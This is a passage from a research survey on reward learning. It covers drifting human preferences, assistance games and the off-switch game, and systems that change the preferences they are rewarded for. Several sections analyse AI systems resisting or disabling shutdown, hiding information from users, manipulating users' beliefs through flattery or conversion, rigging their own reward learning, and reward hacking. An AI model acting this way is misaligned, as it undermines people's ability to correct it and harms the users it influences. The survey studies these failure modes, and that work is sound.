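If the preference is constant, the filter's error is five times that of the plain average, and the gap grows with more data. After 10,000 judgements, the average's error is 0.0001, while the filter's is still 0.050.

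Developers therefore need to know how fast preferences drift. In this model, the expected squared difference between two judgements made k steps apart is 2 + 0.01k, which is about 2 for neighbouring judgements and 3 for judgements 100 steps apart. Noise contributes the constant 2, and drift contributes the 0.01k. Repeating some questions after short and long intervals would let a developer estimate both. Real comparisons are less informative than these numerical measurements. When a person is equally likely to pick either answer, a single Bradley–Terry choice is about as informative as a measurement with a variance of 4. With that much noise, the filter's error would settle at about 0.195.

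### Discounting old comparisons

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply this idea to language models. They let the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on time, then fit the reward for the present by giving older comparisons less weight. If T is the present and a person made a comparison at time t, its term in the loss is

−γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

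where r is the present reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a comparison's weight halves about every 14 time steps. As γ approaches 1, the ordinary loss returns. Son and colleagues use this weighting in direct preference optimisation, and the only extra data they need is the time of each comparison.

They also prove a limit on the regret, which here means how much present reward the trained policy gives up compared with the best policy for present preferences. The proof covers policies whose scores are linear in d known features, and it assumes that the starting policy produces a wide enough range of answers. The true parameters may change gradually or suddenly, but the total distance they move cannot exceed a known budget B. For n comparisons spread evenly over time, the regret grows no faster than

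d × √B × n^(−1/4)

apart from constants and logarithms. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Under the usual limit for fixed rewards, which shrinks as n^(−1/2), it takes only four times as many.

The result assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per time step, so more data means a longer history. If preferences keep drifting at a steady rate, the budget B grows in proportion to n, and the limit rises with more data instead of falling. The theorem is therefore reassuring if preferences change by a bounded amount, as in one shift in public opinion, but not if they never stop changing. This agrees with the tracking filter, whose error likewise stops falling. The recommended γ also depends on B, which a developer would have to guess.

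Son and colleagues tested the method on the chat model Llama 2 7B with simulated preference drift. In one test, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps. The reward model PairRM chose the preferred answer in each comparison up to a certain step, and another reward model, ArmoRM, chose afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, ordinary direct preference optimisation mostly learned the old preferences. Across this test and a similar one that switched from helpfulness to safety, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by up to 20 percentage points. When the old and new labels agreed on 30% or more of the comparisons, the methods performed about equally well.

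One test of gradual change used survey answers that shifted from American opinion towards that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and about 55% without it. Son and colleagues also tried adding the date to each prompt and leaving the weights unchanged, which hardly helped. A date is a poor stand-in for the circumstances that Stigler and Becker had in mind, because it never recurs and the model has to extrapolate to one it has not seen.

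When preferences did not drift, discounting did as well as the ordinary method, although the filter example suggests it should have done worse. The dataset was probably large enough to hide the loss. With γ = 0.95, the 10,000 weighted comparisons are about as informative as 3,900 equally weighted ones, and Aouad's team found that the benefit of extra comparisons grows very slowly. A developer with a few dozen comparisons from a single user would notice the loss much more. In the test that switched from helpfulness to safety, the team also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

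### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting judgements by age treats all of a person's preferences as equally out of date. A user who used to like concise answers and now wants detailed ones presumably still wants them to be accurate. The filter example can be extended to ten separate features, with 100 judgements of each, where one preference wanders as before and nine stay constant. Averaging all the judgements for each feature gives a total squared error of about 0.43. Tracking all ten features gives 0.55, because unnecessary forgetting on the nine constant features adds more error than tracking removes on the other. Tracking only the changing feature and averaging the rest gives 0.19.

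*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) selectively discounts past evidence about a user's preferences. A small reward model predicts how much each user will like the answers that different language models give. The system shows the user one answer, and the reward model learns from the rating. It also records how much evidence it has about each combination of features. In standard methods this evidence only accumulates, so the system soon stops trying alternatives to the answers it predicts the user will like. PEARL reduces the recorded evidence when its prediction error is larger than the recent average for that user, and only for the combination of features involved. This makes the system more likely to try other answers of that kind.

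The evaluation of PEARL used 1,500 people's ratings of answers from 21 language models, and simulated drift by reversing some users' preferences. Under moderate drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than always showing the answer with the best predicted rating, and 3 to 10 points higher than sliding windows and uniform discounting. Models that stopped learning before the change did worse than random choice. When preferences were stable, PEARL did about as well as always showing the answer with the best predicted rating. Simulated reversals are cleaner than real changes, though. PEARL applied its correction in about 40% of interactions, and because people are inconsistent, a prediction will often miss by more than its recent average even when preferences haven't changed. PEARL would therefore respond to a tired user's careless rating as it would to a new preference.

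A system that learns only from the answers it shows may also miss a change in preferences. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews according to what each user cares about. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, the system's estimates followed with a delay. A version that chose its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that did not, probably because it kept showing material about the aspect that had seemed unimportant.

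### Retraining and delayed judgements

Developers can also collect new comparisons and refit the reward model at intervals. Gao's team recommended this to limit overoptimisation, and it also corrects for drift. But the reward stays fixed between refits while people's preferences change. In the filter example, the error is 0.095 just after a refit and grows by 0.01 with every step, so it reaches about 0.6 after 50 steps. A larger batch of comparisons at each refit could reduce only the initial 0.095. To reduce the rest, developers must refit more often or use a reward model that takes a few recent choices as input, like the one Sun and colleagues trained.

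Frequent refitting needs judgements that are easy to collect. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) gets them from users' replies to the chatbot. A small language model classifies each reply as negative, neutral or positive about the preceding answer, with an accuracy between 70% and 76% on five test sets. These labels regularly update a second model, which supplies the reward for training the chatbot. Some updates use older data instead, so that the second model doesn't forget what it learned before. When Zhang changed the simulated preferences every 500 steps, the second model's scores changed to match. But a friendly reply may mean only that the user enjoyed being agreed with, so the second model could learn to reward sycophancy faster than it would from occasional surveys.

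*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation straight away and again after they may have acted on it. The extension looks for conversations on topics such as travel, shopping or homework. If a related email, such as a hotel booking, later appears in the person's inbox, the extension shows them the conversation again and asks for a new rating. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight people, who rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

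Most revisions were downward. Trust fell in 32 of the 40 cases where it changed, and accuracy ratings fell in 20 of the 23 cases where they changed. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer existed.

This participant had wanted accurate information all along and later found out that they had not received it. Such delayed ratings correct for what evaluators could not see at first, so a developer should treat them as better measurements of the same preference, and should not discount the earlier ratings merely because they are old. Other revisions may reflect a real change in what someone values, and ratings alone cannot distinguish these cases. The participants' explanations help, which supports Keswani's case for asking for reasons.

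The study is too small to show how often people revise their judgements. Most of the recorded conversations concerned homework. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not remain significant after correcting for the five kinds of rating tested. Being asked again may also have prompted people to be more critical. A comparison group that rated conversations twice, with no related event in between, would show how much of the fall came from being asked again.

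Delayed ratings could have helped in a case like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, where OpenAI relied too much on immediate reactions. Someone who approves of flattering advice on Monday may think less of it on Friday, after acting on it. But if months of flattery have changed what that person wants from an assistant, the Friday rating will be favourable too. Discounting, selective forgetting and refitting would all record that rating as the person's latest preference, because these methods are based on the assumption that the system did not cause the change.

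## Systems that stay uncertain about what the person wants

Most of the methods described so far fit a reward to human judgements and then train a policy to pursue it as though it were correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different arrangement, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward is. The machine starts with a probability for each reward the person might have and treats the person's actions as evidence about which one is right.

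The machine learns to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. If someone makes coffee every morning, the machine should learn to bring that person coffee, not to seek coffee for itself.

### One reward, known only to the person

An assistance game is an MDP with two players, a person and a machine. Its reward depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person observes θ, at the start of the game, but both players know its prior distribution.

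Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a machine make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The person makes two items. The machine watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a machine that sees two staples will infer that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the machine will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's. In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

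The shared reward gives people a reason to teach, even though the game doesn't reward teaching directly. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for this because it assumes that people act as if the machine were not there. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions, the machine behaved much better after demonstrations chosen to be informative than after expert demonstrations. The machine must be able to interpret informative demonstrations, though. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that the machine's belief after an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

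Planning for two players with private information is extremely hard in general, but it is simpler here because the only private information is θ. The problem can be restated as one for a coordinator who doesn't know θ and gives the person a rule listing what to do for each possible value. The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP, whose hidden state is the state of the world together with θ. The machine can then act on its current probabilities for θ without storing the observations that produced them.

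The number of possible rules still grows very quickly. Three actions and ten possible rewards give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the fact that the person has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also allows for people who don't choose perfectly.

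### Learning while acting

In 2020 Rohin Shah and others compared assistance with the usual approach, in which a system learns a reward and then optimises it. They proved that if the person's way of behaving is fixed, finding the machine's best policy means solving a POMDP. The reward remains a hidden part of the problem while the machine acts, so the machine can benefit from learning more about it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) built on the POMDP result.

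Suppose a user wants a chart either in colour or in black and white, with equal probability. The right version is worth 10, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking the user subtracts 1. A system that has finished learning can only average the two possibilities, so it values each version at 5 and picks one. A system that can still learn asks and gets 9. It could also start with work that is useful either way, such as collecting the data, and leave the colours until last.

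Staying uncertain about what the user wants helps a machine because it leaves room to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the machine is working alone and can't learn more from the user, its best policy is to maximise the reward averaged over its beliefs about what the user wants. A reward model that represents its uncertainty therefore makes little difference unless the policy can act to reduce that uncertainty.

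### When a machine gains by deferring

The same team applied the idea to shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) give the machine three choices. It can carry out an action at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the machine off.

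For example, suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good for the person and −20 if it is harmful. The table shows the expected reward for acting at once and for deferring to people who decide correctly at different rates.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Act at once | Defer, person always right | Defer, person right 90% of the time | Defer, person right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
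| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 2.0 |
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |

When the chance of harm is 20%, deferring to a perfectly reliable person doubles the expected reward, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The gain shrinks as the person becomes less reliable and disappears when they are right two times in three. It also shrinks as the machine becomes more certain. If the person is right 90% of the time, the machine does better by acting at once when the chance of harm is below about 5%.

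Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a machine whose belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its worth, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit of a switch that responds to what the person wants, and the second is the loss the machine would expect if the switch operated at random. If the person never errs and μ is 1, the gain is 0.40 when σ is 2, 0.08 when σ is 1, and 0.004 when σ is 0.5. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, with a fallible person, the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

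A machine sometimes shouldn't defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't make machines safe simply by maximizing their uncertainty, because a machine with no information about the person's wishes can't tell which actions are worth proposing. In the team's simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real evidence. Adding uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer but lowered the value, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from.

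### Treating a written reward as evidence

People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the written function as evidence about the designer's intention. Its key assumption, in the words of *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), is that designers tend to choose a proxy that leads to "high true utility behavior" in the training environment. By Bayes' rule,

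probability of a true reward, given the proxy ∝ its prior probability × the chance that the designer would then have written this proxy

A designer tests a delivery robot on maps with pavements and lawns, and writes a reward that has a penalty for driving on lawns but none for ice. A robot that takes this reward literally will cross a frozen pond to save time. Under inverse reward design, the lawn penalty is strong evidence that the designer wants the robot to stay off lawns, because without it the robot would have behaved badly on the test maps. The robot can't infer anything about ice from the lack of a penalty, because no test map had any ice. If crossing ice is equally likely to be worth 0 or −100, and the shortcut saves 5, the average value of crossing is −45, so the robot goes round.

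Averaging the possible rewards isn't always enough. If ice is equally likely to have a reward of −100 or 100, its average reward is 0 and the robot still favors the shortcut. *Inverse Reward Design* has the robot plan to avoid states whose reward is highly uncertain. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that this reduced reward hacking in experiments, and describes systems that ask people about the uncertain states. The robot must also be able to tell that something is new, because if its sensors register ice as pavement, it will cross without treating the reward as uncertain.

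### People who are still finding out

In an assistance game the person knows θ, but people often discover what they like by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this as a repeated choice among options whose average rewards nobody knows at first. In each round the person suggests an option, the machine chooses that one or another, and the person experiences the reward. The machine sees only the suggestions, not the rewards.

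If the person knew their preferences and only occasionally chose wrongly, the machine could choose whichever option they had suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that it would then make only a finite number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasted. The same policy can fail badly with someone who is still learning what they like. Suppose someone's usual café is good half the time and a new one is good 80% of the time, and they go wherever has been better so far. One time in five, their first visit to the new café disappoints them and they never return. A machine that copies their most frequent choice will then keep choosing the worse café indefinitely.

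A better assistant occasionally sends the person back to neglected options. If the person most often suggests the option with the best record so far, this exploration is enough for the pair to eventually settle on the best option.

People who learn well alone aren't always the easiest to help. A person who follows the crude strategy of staying with an option after a reward and switching after a failure never settles on one option. But if every reward is either 0 or 1, the machine can infer the last reward exactly from the person's next suggestion, and so can do the learning itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this pair scored 3.5 points less than always choosing the best option would have, while the best strategy without assistance scored 3.2 points less.

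An assistant with a wrong model of the learner can be worse than no assistant. One simulated learner chose the option that had performed best so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. An assistant with the correct model of this learner raised the total reward by 2.13, while an assistant that assumed the learner already knew its own preferences lowered it by 3.95. These learners were all simple programs, and nobody knows how closely real people resemble them. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, also warns that strategies in which the person's actions serve as a code can perform arbitrarily badly if the machine decodes them wrongly.

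### Building houses in Minecraft

Early assistance games had at most about ten possible rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft and only the person can see the blueprint. The building area has 1,100 cells, each holding one of ten block types (including air), and there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

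PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing because placing blocks usually lost points early in training. The best of several variants built only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. A neural network uses both players' actions so far to predict which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. In the same test, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

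The team also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. Programs that simply pursued the goal finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Programs that imitated recordings of five people predicted individual actions well but finished only about 9% of the house. The most realistic model combined imitation with search and finished 26%.

Using this model, Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant, AssistanceZero, with two others trained by imitation. One worked like autocomplete, and the other also learned from recordings of an expert human assistant. The simulated person needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the imitation assistants, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Sixteen people then built houses under different conditions and rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero 3.1, the second imitation assistant 1.7 and an expert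 human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero would remove the rest of a mistake after they removed one or two misplaced blocks.

This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, but the comparison leaves out full RLHF, which the team thought would be hard to apply because single moves are difficult to judge. The expert recordings came from only nine sessions, so the second imitation assistant might have improved with more recordings. Training also used exact blueprints, which supplied a correct reward for every block.

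Nobody has exact specifications, like blueprints, for most of what people ask of a chatbot. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large set of task descriptions, then having one language model play the user and another judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and little to gain by fooling the simulated user, since the judge would be given the real task. But the judge's verdict is still a proxy reward, so optimising hard against it could bring back the problems of learned reward models.

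### Errors that uncertainty does not cover

The case for deference assumes that the machine's probabilities are sensible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a one-in-ten chance that the code contains a sign error, which makes the machine value the bad case at 54 instead of −50. With that error, the machine prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, so it has no reason to obey an order to stop.

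The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which loses the person 2.5 points on average. The game's best outcome is worth 2 points, so no strategy gives the person a positive expected score. An off switch that the machine may ignore doesn't help. If designers force the machine to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an average score of 0.9. This works only if the machine can't avoid situations where the switch is available.

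The sign-error example shows that uncertainty about θ protects against only those mistakes that the designers included among the possibilities. It isn't a reason to prefer fixed rewards, because an ordinary reward maximiser with the same error would do just as much damage. Widening the possibilities helps, but Carey notes that reasoning about every possible reward is intractable, and therefore favours shutdown mechanisms that depend on less being correct, such as one small module that engineers can verify. The limits on inferring preferences from behaviour make the concern more pressing, because an error in the model of the person can also produce confident mistakes.

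A related objection is that deference is temporary. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A machine that is uncertain about what people want may do best to study them until it has learned enough, and then stop deferring. In the off-switch example, with a 20% chance of harm and a person who is right 90% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8. If the machine could disable the switch, find out for itself whether the action is harmful and then decide, it would get 8, minus any loss from finding out. It would therefore disable the switch whenever that loss was less than 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could create this incentive.

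Defenders can correctly reply that a machine that has learned what people want does no harm by acting on it, as with the car and the toddler. But from outside, that machine looks the same as one that is confidently wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether the true reward was among the possibilities the machine started with. More evidence should make the machine safer if it was, but will otherwise make the machine stop accepting correction while it is still wrong.

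### An assistant that restricts what people see

Even without any such error, an ideal assistant may keep information from the person it helps. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. In its first example, however, the assistant gains by revealing its failures. The assistant tries to install some software, with a 50% chance of success. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the user should not run the experiment, so the outcome is worth 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average outcome is worth 0.5. RLHF, by contrast, can train a policy to hide its failures.

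Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to hide anything to reach the best joint result. But suppose the assistant knows which versions of a package are compatible with the user's other software and cannot tell the user. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list the user sees. A user who knows about this policy learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can send messages freely, it no longer needs to remove anything, although in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

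Another incentive arises when the person picks whatever is best at the moment. In one example, a user chooses between two computers with ordinary processors, and the assistant disguises one as a machine with a graphics processor to learn which kind the user prefers and serve them better later. Many people would still object to the disguise, and the model does not account for that objection unless θ includes a dislike of being misled.

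The third incentive comes from human error. A user must choose between two command options. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which option is better, leaving it with an expected value of 4. If the user follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the average result is about 3.86 with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary, so a good assistant would show the summary. This advantage depends on the Boltzmann model, in which a user who knows which option is better will still often choose the worse one if little is at stake.

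Private information also weakens the result about shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that even machines assisting perfectly rational people sometimes avoid shutdown in optimal play. Suppose only the machine can see whether a backup exists, and only the user can see whether some files are old. With a backup, deleting the files is worth 10 if they are old and 5 if they are new. Without one, it is worth 10 if they are old and −20 if they are new. Keeping the files is worth 0. If all four cases are equally likely and the machine always asks before deleting, the user should refuse whenever the files are new, and the average is 5. If the machine deletes without asking when there is a backup, and asks otherwise, the average is 6.25. A machine that could reliably tell the user about the backup would lose nothing by asking.

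### A hidden reward that stays the same

In assistance games, the machine cannot observe the reward, but the standard version still assumes that the reward never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reward parameter θ "static", as do Emmons and colleagues. The assistive bandit makes the same assumption, since its learners change their choices as they discover fixed rewards. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that doubt about which utility function someone has is different from doubt about whether they have one at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that machines should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither ranks two outcomes nor considers them equally good.

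A machine that assumes preferences are static will be too confident if they drift. In the earlier tracking example, averaging 100 judgements gives an expected squared error of 0.01 if the preference is fixed, but 0.34 if it wanders. Suppose this preference is the worth of a proposed action, and the machine estimates it at 0.5. If the preference wanders, the off-switch formula gives a gain of about 0.06 from deferring to a perfectly reliable person. A machine that assumes an error of 0.01 would calculate a gain of almost exactly zero. Even a slight drawback to asking would then stop it from asking, although the person may have changed their mind.

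Designers can let θ change by modeling how it changes within the POMDP. The machine then never becomes fully certain of θ, so it keeps a reason to consult the person. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated game in which each round's reward depends on a hidden preference specific to that round. The assistant sees the person's action and, after acting, the reward, but not the reward a different action would have brought. If an assistant's actions could also shape later preferences, it could raise its total reward by making the person easier to satisfy, as Alice's assistant might.

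## Systems that change the preferences they are rewarded for satisfying

Carroll and colleagues introduced the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which, unlike a model with one fixed reward function, can represent an assistant that gains reward by making a person easier to satisfy.

### A person with more than one reward function

A DR-MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a set of cognitive states. A cognitive state, written θ, covers everything in the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. A transition rule gives the joint probability of the next state and the next cognitive state, so an action can change the world, the person or both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ.

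An MDP assigns one reward to taking a given action in a given state, while a DR-MDP assigns one for every cognitive state, including those the person is not in at the time. For example, someone who is sober can have a view about how an assistant should treat them when they are drunk. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, it is the natural choice. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

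In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob values being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he values it at 100. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 10 to him while he holds his ordinary views. If Bob's views at each step determine the reward for that step, the totals are as follows:

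| Step | Reward for showing the theories | Total so far | Total so far for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 40 |

Converting Bob loses reward only at the first step, because after that he judges as a believer. From the third step on, converting him earns more reward than leaving him alone, and this would also be true if leaving him alone earned 0.

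Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if, compared with a policy that always does nothing, it changes how likely the person's cognitive state is to take each possible course. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person. In Bob's case, maximising the total over three or more steps creates such an incentive.

This definition is broader than some earlier ones because it also counts side effects. An objective that rewarded only random behaviour would create an influence incentive if behaving randomly happened to change the person. The definition also needs a do-nothing policy, which can be hard to specify. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their model of one, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

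Influence in this sense isn't always bad. In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges while tired but welcomes them once she has energy. The rewards and transitions are the same as in Bob's example, yet many people who would object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana. Rewards and transitions alone therefore cannot determine which influence is acceptable.

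### Which preferences training serves

Standard training maximises a sum of rewards. In a DR-MDP, that sum is incomplete until someone specifies which cognitive state judges each step:

total = sum over steps t of R_θ(state, action, next state), with θ to be chosen for each t

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods make this choice implicitly. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually count engagement, such as clicks, as reward. Each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, so the system is rewarded for satisfying their current preferences. Bob's scores in the table follow the same rule, which rewards a system for moving people into cognitive states that yield more engagement.

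Maximising total reward, with each step scored by the person's preferences at that time, can favour an action that the person rejects in every cognitive state. Suppose that in the first state, doing nothing earns 5 and influencing the person earns 0, while in the second, doing nothing earns 25 and influencing the person earns 20. Influence leads to the second state, and doing nothing leads back to the first. The person prefers doing nothing by 5 points in both states. But over three steps starting in the first state, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

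A defender of this objective could say that the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If he really objected to becoming a believer, his −100 should grow with the length of the interaction until conversion no longer increased the total reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob the believer could then raise his own figure until conversion increased the total again, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop. Adding up rewards from different cognitive states makes sense only if they share a scale, and current reward-learning methods do not ensure this.

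A reward model that developers fit once and then optimise over long interactions serves a person's initial preferences. The system can still have a reason to change the person, even though later preferences don't count. If Bob has his ordinary views when the developers fit the reward model, the best policy leaves him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories at that point, the best policy keeps showing them to him, and if some chance event then freed him of the belief, the system would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward model later may not help, because a person whom the system has kept in the same cognitive state may express the same preference again.

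A system that serves a person's initial preferences can also drive the person away from them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing this ambition, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, and each further step as a poet is worth −10 to him. A system that maximises Derek's initial reward function will encourage him to become a poet and stay one.

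RLHF can be read as serving final preferences, since the judge evaluates a response after reading all of it. People often judge better in hindsight, but this objective ignores any objection that the system removes before the evaluation. In Bob's case, converting him now scores higher than doing nothing after a single step. Showing him the theories scores 100, because he is a believer by the time he evaluates it, and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery and deception in chatbots could be understood as ways of winning over the judge before the evaluation.

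The next table gives the best policy for Bob under each objective, including a myopic objective that counts only the reward for the current step.

| Preferences served | Bob starts with his ordinary views | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Current, over three or more steps | Convert him | Keep him a believer |
| Initial | Do nothing | Keep him a believer |
| Final | Convert him | Keep him a believer |
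| Current, one step at a time | Do nothing | Keep him a believer |

These matches between training methods and objectives are interpretations. Carroll and colleagues list RLHF for language models under both final and myopic preferences, because the classification depends on what counts as a step. If each word fragment is a step, the judge's verdict comes after many steps and reflects any change of mind during reading. If the whole response is one step, training optimises only one step ahead. The matches also assume that the system can infer the person's cognitive state from what it observes and that different people change in the same ways. Without these assumptions, a reward model combines judgements from many people in different cognitive states and doesn't correspond to any single state. In ordinary RLHF, the judge is a paid annotator, so any direct incentive is to influence the annotator,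 not the later user.

### Learning a reward while acting on it

A system could avoid serving outdated preferences by continuing to learn the reward while it acts, but it may then gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent for career advice and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The child will earn a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and only 1 under the doctor's.

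If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, because the learner's actions change the reward function it can expect to learn. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child cannot alter, and the process is uninfluenceable. In a middle case, each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability. The child's choice of parent does not change the odds, so the process is unriggable, but it can still change which goal the child ends up with.

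A learner that can rig the process may accept a sure loss to do so. Suppose that asking the mother subtracts 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, since 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet it gets 9 instead of 10 under the banker reward function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor one, so asking her is worse under both. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never does this when the process is unriggable. Any riggable process can lead to such a loss under some reassignment of the reward functions that its answers produce.

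Unriggable processes can also fail. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and it is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps them, the chance that its reward favours white is one half. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

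The team also trained agents in a small grid world with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Every move subtracted 0.1, and an agent that had asked neither parent gave the two careers equal weight. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to take the money without asking. Under the equal weighting, this was worth half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, or 4.9, whereas an agent that had asked could have earned at most 0.7. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, taking the money was worth −0.1.

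A possible remedy is to base the reward on what people would have said if the system had not interfered. Armstrong and colleagues imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that people would have written in an envelope an hour from now if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still put a note in the envelope, but it would gain nothing, because the note is no evidence of what people would have written. In the grid world, an agent trained on this principle went straight to the stethoscope and earned 0.9. Outside a grid world, somebody would have to specify and estimate what people would have said, which is much harder.

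According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This complicates the proposal by Marklund and colleagues to make capable systems safer by continually updating their rewards. The standard assistance game avoids this problem only because it treats the person's reward as fixed. But rigging can occur even when nobody's preferences change, as in the example of the two parents, who keep their opinions throughout while the child selects which one to hear.

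### Longer and shorter planning

Converting Bob is worthwhile only from the third step, so a system that planned one or two steps ahead would not convert him. This suggests training systems to be short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues find that the length of the planning horizon affects influence in three ways, some of which increase it and some of which reduce it.

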